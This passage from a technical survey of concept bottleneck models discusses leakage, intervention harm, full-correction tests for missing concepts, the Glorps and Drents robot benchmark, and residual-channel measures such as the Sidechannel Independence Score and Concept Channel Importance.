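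The drawback of rounding is that it removes information about the encoder's uncertainty from the predictor's input. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which the concept is ambiguous for one class of inputs and clear for the other. A score near 0.5 therefore reveals the class, so predictors reached 99.7% accuracy with graded scores and only 51.9% with rounded ones. As a compromise, they ran the encoder many times, randomly switching off some of its neurons each time, then rounded the result of each run and averaged the rounded results. This method reached 95.2% accuracy on the ambiguous data and 50.2% on the digits, where accuracy should be at chance.

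They describe the averaged votes as free of leaked information, but under Makonnen and colleagues' formula the votes on the ambiguous data do leak, because they carry information about the answer that the concept's true value doesn't. Whether an encoder's genuine uncertainty counts as leakage depends on the definition, but counting it seems right when testing a vocabulary. If the ambiguity of a beak helps to identify the species, then "the beak is hard to classify" is itself a property that matters to the task and is missing from the vocabulary.

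### Estimating leakage from data

The two entropies are unknown for a real dataset, so Makonnen and colleagues estimate them with two classifiers. One predicts the answer from the true concept values alone, and the other also uses the scores. For each held-out example, they take the negative logarithm of the probability each classifier gave to the correct answer. Each classifier's average estimates one of the entropies, and the difference between the two averages estimates the leakage. This requires realistic probabilities, so the method first rescales each classifier's probabilities to match how often it is right.

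To check the method, Makonnen and colleagues generated artificial data with controlled leakage. Some features of each input determined the true concept values, and others affected only the scores and the answer. They tested 30 levels of leakage, with 50 or 200 concepts and between 500 and 10,000 examples. In nearly every setting, the estimates fell as the true leakage fell. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, gave the steadiest results. Random forests, another tree-based method, often gave negative estimates, even though true leakage cannot be negative.

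Those tests show that the estimate moves in the right direction, but not that it gives the right number of bits. An imperfect classifier overestimates the uncertainty. The estimate is therefore too high if the first classifier is poor, and too low or even negative if the second classifier is poor. In a preliminary test, Makonnen and colleagues trained actual bottleneck models on artificial data. The estimated leakage fell as training gave more weight to predicting the concepts correctly.

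Parisini and colleagues measure leakage for each concept in two ways. *Concepts-task leakage* compares how much information the concept's score (Ĉᵢ) contains about the answer (Y) with how much its true value (Cᵢ) contains. *Interconcept leakage* makes the same comparison for information about the other concepts (Cⱼ). In Espinosa Zarlenga's summary, the first kind is present when I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y) and the second when I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ), where I is mutual information. Parisini and colleagues report that these measures strongly predict how a model behaves under interventions. They also found that *concept embedding models*, which represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one, leak substantially whatever the training settings.

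They found that leakage rises when the vocabulary lacks a concept, and also when the predictor combines the concepts by the wrong rule. Suppose the answer is the XOR of two concepts in the vocabulary. A linear predictor can't compute XOR from the concepts' true values, but in joint training the encoder can lower the error by shifting the first concept's score up or down according to the answer. Concepts-task leakage then rises even though the vocabulary contains both concepts.

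The conditional measure I(Y;Ĉ|C) stays at zero in this example because the two true values already determine the answer. In theory, it can separate the two causes, but an estimate of it may not. If the classifier that uses only the true values is also too simple to learn the rule, the estimate of H(Y|C) will be too high, and a concept will wrongly appear to be missing. A developer who finds leakage by either method should run the earlier check with more flexible predictors before adding to the vocabulary.

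### Training a score to hold only its concept

Almudévar and colleagues trace leakage to the usual training objective, which requires each score to contain enough information to predict its concept but doesn't limit what else the score contains. They say that concept bottleneck models never had a bottleneck, because in the extreme case a single score could encode the entire input and still satisfy the objective.

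The *minimal concept bottleneck model* adds a second requirement, that the concept's true value should be enough to predict the score. For a yes-or-no concept, training penalises the squared distance between the score and a target, which is +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. The model also adds random noise to each score, which blurs the fine differences that leakage depends on. An intervention can then set the score to +3 or −3, without the percentile workaround that Koh and colleagues used.

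If this training succeeds completely, the predictor can use only the concepts, so they limit its accuracy. This helps a developer who wants to find gaps in the vocabulary, because the gaps show up as errors, but it is a problem for a developer who has to deploy the model without changing the vocabulary.

### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues from the deployer's perspective that real vocabularies are nearly always incomplete, so a model that leaks nothing will be inaccurate, and few people will use an inaccurate model for its explanations. In a bird task with 22 of the usual 112 concepts, a model trained to avoid leakage identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time. A model with a residual channel (500 unnamed values alongside the 22 concept scores) was correct 73.3% of the time. Both models predicted the listed concepts about equally well.

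Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* when it meets two conditions, and assumes that each concept's representation splits into a part C̄ᵢ that an intervention changes and a remainder Rᵢ that it doesn't.

*Sufficiency* requires the remainders, taken together as R, to hold everything about the answer that the input contains and the listed concepts lack:

I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C)

*Localisation* requires the changeable part of each concept to contribute as much about the answer, given the rest of the model's representation, as the concept's true value contributes given the other true values:

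I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ)

The subscript −i means "all concepts except i". In the bird example, sufficiency would mean the song is recorded somewhere in R. Localisation would mean beak shape is recorded in the beak score, where a person can change it, and not also copied into R.

To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for the task error that remains after every listed concept is set to its true value. The remaining uncertainty about Y is H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C). H(Y|C) depends only on the data, so training can reduce the error only by putting more of the information about Y that C lacks into R. This assumes that interventions leave R intact and that the predictor is flexible enough to use it.

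No comparable method exists for localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that it tends to follow anyway, because reading a concept from the place where it is always correct is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. In an experiment that supports this, Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network with no concept training and overwrote 22 of its neurons with true concept values during training. The network learned to respond properly to interventions, and the neurons came to track the concepts fairly well even without being overwritten.

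The leaky model with 500 unnamed values also appeared to use the listed concepts in the same way as the leak-free model. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the two predictors, and on average 4.31 of the five were the same. Two leak-free models trained from different random starts shared 4.45. This is reassuring about the named concepts, but it is weak evidence about the rest of the model, because hundreds of small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The additional 26 percentage points of accuracy had to come from information that the leak-free model's concept scores didn't supply.

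### When a correct correction makes the answer worse

Suppose a person confirms that a bird scored at 0.91 in the table above has a hooked beak, and the software replaces that score with 0.98, the usual value for "present". The model now classifies the bird as species A when it is B. If someone confirms every beak in the dataset, accuracy falls from 100% to 90%, although every confirmation is correct.

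Verghese and colleagues call this *intervention harm*. Let R_S be the model's average error on the task after people have set the concepts in a set S to their true values, and R_∅ its average error with no corrections (these are errors, unrelated to the remainders R above). The harm is

η(S) = R_S − R_∅

A positive value means the corrections made things worse. *Full* harm is the value when S contains every listed concept, and *partial* harm is the value when it contains only some. Partial harm matters more in practice, since few overseers have time to check hundreds of concepts.

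In the beak example, the correction destroys the leaked information, so the leakage is not benign by Espinosa Zarlenga's definition. Verghese and colleagues prove that the harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely.

Their proof uses one listed concept C and one unlisted concept U, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The answer is Y = C + bU, where b is greater than 1. The encoder's estimate of C, written Ĉ, is wrong with a small probability p. The residual channel holds Z, which is 0 if Ĉ and U are equal and 1 if they differ. The predictor can work out U from Z and Ĉ, so it computes the answer from Ĉ and U.

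Let b = 10 and take an input with C = 1 and U = 0, so that the right answer is 1. The encoder wrongly outputs Ĉ = 0, which equals U, so Z is 0. The predictor infers that U = 0 and outputs 0, which is off by 1. Now a person corrects Ĉ to 1. Z is still 0, so the predictor infers that U equals the corrected value, 1, and outputs 1 + 10 × 1 = 11, which is off by 10. If the encoder is wrong on a fraction p of inputs, correcting it raises the average squared error from p to b²p, a hundredfold increase. At p = 0.01, Z falls short of perfect sufficiency by only 0.08 bits out of 1.

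The theorem depends on how one measures error. The correction changes the answer only for inputs that the model already had wrong, and they stay wrong, so counting right and wrong answers would show no harm. As p shrinks, the harm stays large only if b grows, which spreads out the possible answers. The theorem also conflicts less with the case for benign leakage than it might seem to, because Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that the two conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a model to be both accurate and responsive to corrections. The result also depends on how the predictor uses the representation, which neither condition constrains.

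### Harm and incomplete vocabularies

Verghese and colleagues first measured how often harm occurs in models trained on artificial data with five listed concepts and two to fifteen unlisted ones. They tested every possible order of correcting the five. In models without special training, 84% of the orders included a point where the corrections so far had made the model worse. When the answer depended more on unlisted concepts, full harm was greater and harmful orders were more common, but the worst partial harm was no greater.

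They then drew 80 vocabularies of 50 concepts each from CUB's 312 attributes. For each vocabulary, they estimated H(Y|C)/H(Y), the share of uncertainty about the species that remains once the concept values are known. The estimates ranged from 0.60 to 0.86. They trained three models per vocabulary and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Models with less complete vocabularies showed more harm of every kind, though the associations were modest.

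The link between harm and missing concepts is less certain on the bird data than on the artificial data, because the "true" values are the crowdworkers' noisy per-image records. A vocabulary with noisier attributes will leave more uncertainty about the species and give the model more false corrections. Both effects would make harm appear to result from incompleteness even if missing concepts played no part.

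Verghese and colleagues compared ordinary training with Espinosa Zarlenga's added term and with their own *monotonic* term. Espinosa Zarlenga's term penalises errors only after every concept has been corrected, so it doesn't limit errors when only some have been. The monotonic term takes a random set of corrected concepts, corrects one more, and penalises any increase in the error. It adjusts the residual channel and the predictor but not the concept scores, so that the model can't reduce the penalty by making its scores less accurate.

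| Training on bird data | Full harm | Worst partial harm | Orders with some harm | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espinosa Zarlenga's term | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.2% |
| Both terms | Not given here | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.1% |

With ordinary training, full harm was 0.0198 and accuracy was 77.9%. Espinosa Zarlenga's term removed the full harm, but nearly every order of correction still had a harmful stretch. Adding the monotonic term cut the worst partial harm by more than 90%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

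All of these harms are small. Verghese and colleagues measure error by the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct species, so a harm of 0.0054 lowers that probability by about half a percent of its value. They also count an order as harmful if the error rises by more than one part in a hundred million at any point, so the 91.2% includes many increases too small for an overseer to notice.

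Neither training term adds a concept to the vocabulary, so the 80 bird vocabularies were as incomplete after the new training as before. The models built on them still responded better to corrections. An overseer therefore can't conclude that the vocabulary covers the task just because a model's answers improve steadily with each correction.

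## Correcting every concept to expose what is missing

Verghese and colleagues showed that correcting some of a model's concepts can raise its error, whether or not the vocabulary lacks a concept. The error that remains after correcting all of them is more informative. In the *full-correction test*, a developer replaces every predicted concept with its true value, runs the predictor f again and counts the wrong answers. The concept detectors can't cause these errors, because the predictor no longer uses their output. The remaining possible causes are that the vocabulary lacks a concept, the predictor combines the concepts by the wrong rule, or the label depends partly on chance.

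The remaining error is the sum of these three parts. Write err_f for the error rate of the model's own rule on true concept values, err_C for the lowest error rate that any rule could reach from those values, and err_XC for the lowest rate that any rule could reach from those values and the full input together. Then

err_f = (err_f − err_C) + (err_C − err_XC) + err_XC

The first bracket is the error added by a poor rule, the second is the error added by missing concepts, and the last term is the error due to chance. The test measures only err_f, so a developer has to train other models to estimate the rest. The second bracket can be zero even when the vocabulary is incomplete, if the missing information changes how confident one should be in the best guess but never changes the guess.

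### What the test needs

The test requires the right answer and the true value of every concept for each test input, and refitting the rule requires the same labels for a training set. The concept labels must describe the individual input. With CUB's per-species labels, correcting every concept leaves no error by construction.

The concepts must also be the predictor's only source of information. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) trained a bird model with 22 listed concepts and 20 unnamed values in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*. With every concept corrected, the model was right more than 90% of the time, but a linear rule that used only the 22 true concept values was right 84.9% of the time. The unnamed values had hidden part of the gap in the concept vocabulary. For a model like this, training a separate predictor on only the true concept values is a safer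 test.

To check whether the rule is at fault, the developer fits a more flexible one, as Parisini and colleagues advise. Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, note that the linear predictors in most bottleneck models can fail at XOR and counting tasks. Saralajew and colleagues tried logistic regression, a two-layer neural network and boosted decision trees on CUB's per-image labels, and the neural network did best. If accuracy stops rising as the rule becomes more flexible, the remaining error is a reasonable estimate of err_C.

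This result can be compared with the accuracy of a *black-box* network, which has no concept layer. If the black box does better, that suggests the input contains information the concepts lack. After Marcou and colleagues cut AwA2's 85 animal concepts to 9, the true concept values gave 76.2% accuracy and the black box reached 92.5%. A more flexible rule for predicting species from concepts wouldn't have closed this gap. Every animal of a species has the same concept values in this dataset, so a linear rule can choose the species whose values match in the most places, and it fails only when two species have identical values.

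If the black box does worse than the concept model, the comparison can't show whether concepts are missing. Marcou and colleagues used only 22 of the usual 112 bird concepts and still beat their black box by 20 percentage points (84.9% against 64.8%), because the black box wasn't very good at recognising birds. A better comparison, which follows from the definition of err_XC, is between a model trained on the true concept values and one trained on those values plus the input, to see whether the input helps.

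### Glorps and Drents

Skirzyński and colleagues built their robots benchmark so that the causes of error would be known. They borrowed the robots from a psychology study of how explanations help people discover new concepts. There are 7,680 distinct robots, drawn as images of 32 × 32 pixels, and each gets a score:

score = 6 × (number of main features) + 8 × (pointy feet) − 3 × (knees) − 2 × (elbows) − 16.5

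The five main features are a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears. The other terms are 1 if the robot has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. A robot is labeled "Glorp" with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−4.2 × score)) and "Drent" otherwise. About 8% of robots score 0.5 or −0.5, and these get the less likely label 11% of the time. Nearly all the others get the expected label, so someone who knew every feature would be right about 99% of the time.

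The researchers trained bottleneck models with two vocabularies. The first contains seven concepts from the rule, including "pointy feet". The second is the list that annotators might draw up from the training sample. It replaces "pointy feet" with a concept for each of the six foot shapes in that sample, although the test set contains ten. They compared both models with a black-box network, which was right 88% of the time.

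| Vocabulary | Before correction | After full correction |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts from the rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Annotators' list | 77.6% | 85.7% |

The corrections improved both models by about the same amount, 7.5 points with the first vocabulary and 8.1 with the second. A large improvement therefore does not indicate that a vocabulary is complete. The models differ in the error that remained after correction, which put one above the black box and the other below it.

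That error is concentrated among robots with unfamiliar feet. With the annotators' list, accuracy was 77% on these robots, which make up 40% of the total, and 92% on the rest. The weighted average is 0.4 × 77% + 0.6 × 92% = 86%, which matches the overall 85.7% apart from rounding. With the concepts from the rule, accuracy was 91% on robots with unfamiliar feet and 93% on the rest.

The overall drop depends on how common the unfamiliar feet are. If only 5% of the test robots had them, the same 15-point difference would lower overall accuracy by less than one point, and a developer who looked only at the average would probably miss it.

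### Where the remaining errors come from

The best accuracy that each vocabulary allows can be calculated from the known rule. Even the first vocabulary is incomplete, because it omits elbows, which affect the label. Elbows matter for the roughly 16% of robots whose other features leave the score close to zero. On these robots the best guess without elbows is right only 55% of the time, which limits overall accuracy to about 93%.

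The 8 points of error after full correction therefore consist of roughly 1 point from chance, 6 points from the missing elbows and 1 point from something else. The model's rule for combining concepts is unlikely to explain the last point, because the model uses logistic regression, which has the same form as the true rule, and it reached 93.0% in training.

A more likely cause is that the experiment didn't correct the concepts for every robot. Skirzyński and colleagues corrected a robot's concepts only if doing so had more than a 20% chance of changing the model's answer, as estimated from the model's own concept probabilities. The other robots kept their predicted concepts, so some detector errors remained. A strict full-correction test would correct every robot.

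For robots with unfamiliar feet, the annotators' list provides neither foot shape nor elbows. The label is then uncertain for the 62.5% of robots that have two or three of the five main features. The best guess on these is right about 64% of the time, and the rest can all be labeled correctly, so the highest accuracy possible with these concepts is 0.625 × 64% + 0.375 × 100%, or about 77%. The model had already reached this limit.

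Errors can also remain when the needed concept is on the list. In another experiment, the researchers required the weight on "has knees" to be zero or positive, as a practitioner with a mistaken belief about knees might. The true weight is negative, so training set it to zero. Accuracy in training fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%, but correcting every concept raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points instead of about 8, because the rule gave the corrected "has knees" concept no weight. Refitting the rule without the constraint would reveal the mistake.

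A second labelling rule produced a subtler false alarm. The rule depends only on mouth, feet and knees and involves almost no randomness. Its data contain only the six familiar foot shapes, so the annotators' list is complete. Full correction still left an error of 5.9%, compared with 2.7% for the concepts from the rule. This is probably because four of the six foot shapes each made up only 0.5% of the training sample, so the model had few examples for learning their weights.

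### Architectures that carry more information

Some bottleneck models pass information about the image to the predictor beyond the listed concepts, so they could in principle recover the missing foot shape. Skirzyński and colleagues tested three of them with the annotators' list:

| Model | Before correction | After full correction |
|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding model | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| Probabilistic bottleneck model | 86.1% | 86.1% |
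| Energy-based bottleneck model | 74.0% | 84.3% |

None of them beat the black box's 88%, and each had a different problem.

The concept embedding model encoded the missing foot shape. The researchers trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to tell pointy feet from flat ones using the model's six embeddings for feet. A probe trained on some of the robots with unfamiliar feet was right at least 99% of the time on the others. But a probe trained on robots with familiar feet was right on 30%, 48%, 58% and 90% of those with unfamiliar feet in four training runs, where guessing would give 50%.

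The model's own predictor had also learned only from familiar feet, so it had the same difficulty. Depending on the run, the difference between pointy and flat feet shifted its output log-odds by 7.6 to 13.3 when the feet were familiar, but by only 0.1 to 7.7 when they weren't. A probe's success at detecting a missing concept in a model is therefore weak evidence that the model can use that concept.

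The probabilistic model handled corrections poorly. When a concept is corrected, the model replaces its image-based embedding with a learned vector for "present" or "absent", trained to match the model's detector. The detector recognises knees no better than chance, so the two vectors for knees are almost identical. Correcting knees therefore replaces information from the image with a vector that barely indicates whether knees are present. Accuracy fell to 83.3% after up to three corrections per robot, then recovered when every concept was corrected. For a model like this, the error after full correction partly reflects how the model applies corrections.

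The energy-based model uses the same image encoding to detect concepts and predict the label. When the researchers retrained it without the concept part of its objective, its accuracy before correction rose by 8 points. They conclude that learning incomplete concepts made the encoding less informative. When the model learned the concepts from the rule instead, it still reached 87.3% before any correction, which supports their conclusion.

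### Giving a model its own answers

Correcting a concept may turn a wrong value into a right one, but it also replaces a graded score, along with any information that has leaked into it. To separate the two effects, Skirzyński and colleagues repeated each intervention with the model's own answer, rounded to yes or no. If the model gave "has antennae" a probability of 0.8, they set the concept to "present", just as they would if a person had confirmed it. Rounding leaves the model's yes-or-no answer unchanged, so any drop in accuracy shows that the model relied on something beyond that answer.

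They ran this control with five vocabularies. Two are described above. The third was the annotators' list with labels from CLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase matches an image. The fourth was a list written by a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the fifth consisted of single words ranked by CLIP. For these last three, the automated vocabularies, the bottleneck model was *label-free*, meaning it learns its concepts from CLIP's scores instead of human labels. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots that received interventions.

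| Vocabulary | Own rounded answers | True values |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts from the rule | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Annotators' list | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Annotators' list, labelled by CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | −5.2 | −5.2 |

The zeros are expected because the standard bottleneck model's predictor already works with yes-or-no values. With the automated vocabularies, a model lost accuracy even when the intervention only repeated its own answers. Replacing those answers with the true values did not improve accuracy, and with CLIP's labels it lowered accuracy slightly further.

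In the full-correction test, lost leakage can look like a missing concept. With the language model's vocabulary, full correction lowered overall accuracy from 72.7% to 64.1%. Some of the remaining 35.9% error comes from discarding the graded scores rather than from the vocabulary.

Corrections can be useful even when the control drops. With the concepts from the rule, the concept embedding model lost 16.4 points when given its own answers but gained 18.0 when given the true values. The 34.4-point difference is the benefit of having the right values, after allowing for the drop caused by the intervention itself.

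Skirzyński and colleagues saw label-free models lose accuracy on real images too. On 25 species from CUB, correcting every concept lowered a label-free model's accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5% but raised the accuracy of a model trained on human annotations from 39.6% to 70.6%. These figures come from a single training run.

### Planted gaps and imperfect labels

Researchers who plant a gap know what is missing, but planted gaps may not resemble natural ones. The robots' features are independent, so no other concept can stand in for foot shape. Real concepts overlap, so removing one has less effect, which is partly why 22 bird concepts still identify most of 200 species. A deleted concept is also one that people can name, but the concept missing from a natural gap may not be. Skirzyński and colleagues say that their benchmarks are for diagnosing models, and they expect a finding to transfer to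 a real task only when the task shares the mechanism behind the finding.

Real data have a different problem, which is that the "true" concept values may be wrong or absent. The researchers checked the ten datasets that appear most often in their survey of 123 papers:

| Dataset | Task | Papers | Noisy labels | Missing labels | Subjective concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Bird species | 72 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
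| AwA2 | Animal species | 22 | Yes | Yes | No |
| CelebA | Facial attributes | 21 | Yes | No | Yes |
| SkinCon | Type of skin lesion | 15 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Derm7pt | Melanoma | 10 | No | No | Yes |
| CheXpert | Chest abnormalities | 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OAI | Severity of knee arthritis | 6 | Could not check | Yes | No |
| PH2 | Melanoma | 4 | No | No | Yes |
| CEBaB | Restaurant ratings | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
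| DTD | Material textures | 4 | No | No | Yes |

Every dataset has at least one of these flaws. CUB, AwA2, CelebA, CEBaB and DTD also lack a well-defined use, meaning nothing practical depends on correcting their concepts.

The developer can't correct a concept whose label is missing, and a subjective concept has no single true value to supply. Noisy labels are the most misleading flaw, because their effect can look just like that of a missing concept. When Skirzyński and colleagues simulated an expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time, correcting every concept from the rule gave 86.0% accuracy, almost the same as the 85.7% from perfect labels with the annotators' list.

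The average quality of the labels isn't enough to predict this effect. A language model that corrected the concepts was also right about 80% of the time, but it raised accuracy only when it used the annotators' list of concepts. When it corrected every concept from the rule, accuracy fell slightly, from 84.5% to 83.6%. Its errors were concentrated on knees, where it was right only half the time. Replacing only its answers about knees with the expert's raised accuracy to 85.7%, and the reverse swap lowered the expert's result from 86.0% to 84.0%. A developer therefore needs to know the error rate for each concept, especially those that the detectors often get wrong.

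On Derm7pt, a set of skin images with seven concepts labelled by clinicians, full correction raised the standard bottleneck model's accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%. The remaining 16.2% error is hard to interpret because it might come from a visual sign that the seven concepts don't cover, a rule that combines the concepts badly, or clinicians' differing judgements about what they saw. Refitting the rule could eliminate the second explanation, but separating the other two would require better concept labels or a model that also uses the images.

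## Residual channels: measuring what bypasses the vocabulary

The full-correction test needs the true value of every concept, which many datasets don't record reliably. Another approach doesn't need these values. It gives the model a *residual channel*, a path by which information reaches the answer without passing through named concepts, and measures how much the model uses it. If the vocabulary covers the task, the channel should add little. The measurement needs only a trained model and unlabelled inputs, but the result depends on the predictor and the training method as well as on the vocabulary.

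Developers usually add a residual channel to improve accuracy rather than to test the vocabulary. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou note in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) that people have less reason to use an interpretable model if it performs worse than the original. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), removing the channel from a language model meant that named and unnamed concepts accounted for its whole internal state by construction, but it sharply reduced the model's capabilities.

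Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when concepts are missing, the remaining ones only partially explain the answers of a model without a residual channel, so leaving out the channel lowers accuracy with no benefit. It seems right that the concepts only partially explain the task, but not that they only partially explain the model's answers. Without a residual channel or leakage, the concepts fully explain those answers, even the wrong ones. An overseer loses that full explanation when the developer adds the channel.

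### Hybrid models and their general form

The simplest design is the *hybrid concept bottleneck model*, which gives the predictor unnamed values alongside the concept scores. Mahinpei and colleagues tried it on their task where the answer is "yes" if at least two of three concepts are present. They labelled two of the concepts and added one unnamed value, hoping it would come to represent the third.

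The unnamed value didn't reliably capture the missing concept. It predicted that concept at 0.4 ± 0.4 across training runs, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In some runs, it contained information about the two listed concepts instead. With joint training, the missing information could also leak through the scores for the two listed concepts.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues fit the concept predictor and freeze it, then fit a second predictor that uses the network's full activations to correct the first one's errors. The model adds the two outputs, so a developer can drop the second to measure how well the concepts do alone.

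Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, show that many such designs are cases of one formula:

p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) × p(z|x) × p(y|c,z)

The sum runs over all values of c and z. The model computes the concepts c and the residual z from the input x, and the predictor p(y|c,z) combines c and z into an answer y. The residual can be a list of numbers, as in a hybrid model, or a choice. In one design, the predictor holds a set of logical rules about the concepts, and z selects the rule to apply.

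### The Sidechannel Independence Score

To measure how much a model relies on z, Debot and Marra run it in two modes. The *default mode* is the formula above. The *bottleneck mode* replaces p(z|x) with a distribution p(z) that is the same for every input, so only the concepts can tell the predictor anything about x. For a residual made of numbers, a developer can set z to its average over the training data. The *Sidechannel Independence Score* (SIS) is the share of inputs on which the two modes give the same answer:

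SIS = P(default answer = bottleneck answer)

Suppose a bird model has a vocabulary of body features and a residual channel that records song. Here are its answers on ten clips:

| Clips | True species | Default answer | Bottleneck answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Cardinal | Cardinal | Cardinal |
| 4–6 | Blue jay | Blue jay | Blue jay |
| 7 | Alder flycatcher | Alder flycatcher | Alder flycatcher |
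| 8 | Alder flycatcher | Willow flycatcher | Alder flycatcher |
| 9–10 | Willow flycatcher | Willow flycatcher | Alder flycatcher |

The answers agree on seven clips, so the SIS is 0.7. Accuracy falls only from 90% to 80%, because the change on clip 8 corrects a mistake. The SIS can also miss some reliance on the residual. On clip 7, the model used the song to identify the bird, but its default guess for a flycatcher without song happens to be the same.

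Ten clips are far too few for a reliable estimate. Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent inputs is likely to stray from the true value:

P(|estimated SIS − true SIS| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality to 0.05 gives a 95% margin of ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)). The margin is ±43 percentage points with ten inputs and about ±4.3 with 1,000. Debot and Marra's example gives an interval of 58% to 62% for an estimate of 60% from 1,000 inputs, which is too narrow, since a margin of ±2 points would require about 4,600 inputs. The usual normal approximation gives a tighter interval, but its margin is still about ±3 points at 1,000 inputs.

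### What it costs to penalise the residual

Debot and Marra tested the score on two tasks. In CelebA, a set of 200,000 celebrity photographs, the models predicted attributes such as "young" from other facial attributes, which don't contain enough information to determine the answer. In MNIST-Addition, the models predicted the sum of two handwritten digits from concepts that identify each digit. These concepts are sufficient, but the rule for combining them is complicated. The researchers rounded every concept to yes or no to limit leakage.

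Models trained only for accuracy had low SIS values, even on MNIST-Addition with a flexible predictor, where the model did not need the residual. Ordinary training does not discourage a model from using an unnecessary residual.

Their remedy is to penalize, during training, any difference between the predictions in the two modes. With this penalty, flexible models on MNIST-Addition reached high accuracy while hardly using the residual. On CelebA, developers could trade accuracy for independence by adjusting the penalty's strength. The penalty raised the SIS more than two existing methods for encouraging the use of concepts did, and it made models respond more to corrections.

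For a linear predictor on CelebA, the best model with the penalty was 84.75% accurate, compared with 84.94% without it. The penalty also moved many of the largest weights used to predict whether a face was young from unnamed values to concepts such as "gray hair". The 0.19-point drop is a lower limit, though, because Debot and Marra picked the most accurate model from a range of penalty strengths, some of them very weak. Making a model fully independent of its residual could reduce accuracy much more.

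### CREAM and the importance of the concept channel

Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure the contribution of the concepts instead of counting changed answers. Their model, CREAM (Concept REAsoning Model), lets a developer specify which concepts may influence which classes. It also gives each class its own single residual value. During training, it switches off the entire residual channel with probability p, which pushes the predictor to use the concepts when possible.

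Their measure, *Concept Channel Importance* (CCI), applies the Shapley value, which ConceptSHAP uses for single concepts, to the two channels as wholes. Let v(c) be the reduction in the model's average error when it has only the concepts, compared with having no information about the input. Let v(z) be the reduction with only the residual, and v(c,z) the reduction with both. Then

φ_c = ½ v(c) + ½ [v(c,z) − v(z)]

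φ_z = ½ v(z) + ½ [v(c,z) − v(c)]

CCI = φ_c / (φ_c + φ_z)

If the reductions are 0.6 for the concepts, 0.8 for the residual and 1.0 for both, then φ_c is 0.4, φ_z is 0.6 and the CCI is 0.4. Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend keeping the CCI above 0.5, where the concepts and the residual contribute equally.

A model can easily pass this threshold with a vocabulary that leaves out a great deal. One of their tasks is to sort photographs of clothing into ten equally common classes using eight broad concepts, such as "tops" and "shoes". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts share one set of concept values, and sandals, sneakers and ankle boots share another. Someone who knows only the true concept values can identify the other four classes but has to guess within each group of three, which gives an accuracy of (4 + 1 + 1) / 10, or 60%.

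CREAM reached 57.1% accuracy on this task without its residual channel and 92.4% with it, yet its CCI was 0.80. Shuffling the residual values among the test images lowered accuracy by 35 percentage points, so at least 35% of the answers changed. CCI rises when the concepts narrow ten classes down to a few, which is useful to know, but it doesn't measure whether they can identify the correct class.

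The individual residual values are more informative. They varied widely between images for classes such as "T-shirt", "shirt" and "ankle boot", but were nearly constant for "trouser" and "dress", which the concepts identify on their own. A developer could use this pattern to find which classes need more concepts. Some methods then match residual directions to named concepts.

### When a complete vocabulary still needs the residual

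Heavy use of the residual doesn't prove that a concept is missing. Debot and Marra show this with two yes-or-no concepts, c₁ and c₂, and an answer y that is their XOR. The vocabulary is complete, but a linear predictor can't compute XOR, so the model uses two residual values to do part of the work:

| c₁ | c₂ | z₁ (only c₁ present) | z₂ (only c₂ present) | y = z₁ + z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
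| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The linear predictor now only has to add z₁ and z₂ to be right on every input. In bottleneck mode, both values are fixed, so the predictor gives the same answer for every input. If the four combinations of c₁ and c₂ are equally common, the SIS is 0.5. A predictor that computes c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂ from the same two concepts and ignores the residual would have an SIS of 1.

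MNIST-Addition has the same problem on a larger scale. The linear models there were accurate only when they depended wholly on the residual, and those that didn't use it were very inaccurate. A model with the same vocabulary that chooses among learned logical rules also did poorly without its residual, although such rules can in principle express addition. When Debot and Marra supplied it with rules from a decision tree and left the vocabulary unchanged, it became almost perfectly accurate and almost fully independent of the residual.

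The residual is also useful when concept detectors are unreliable. If a branch hides a bird's beak, the residual might help identify the species when the beak detector can't. Kalampalikis and colleagues give this as a reason to keep the residual channel even when the vocabulary is complete.

### When the residual duplicates the concepts

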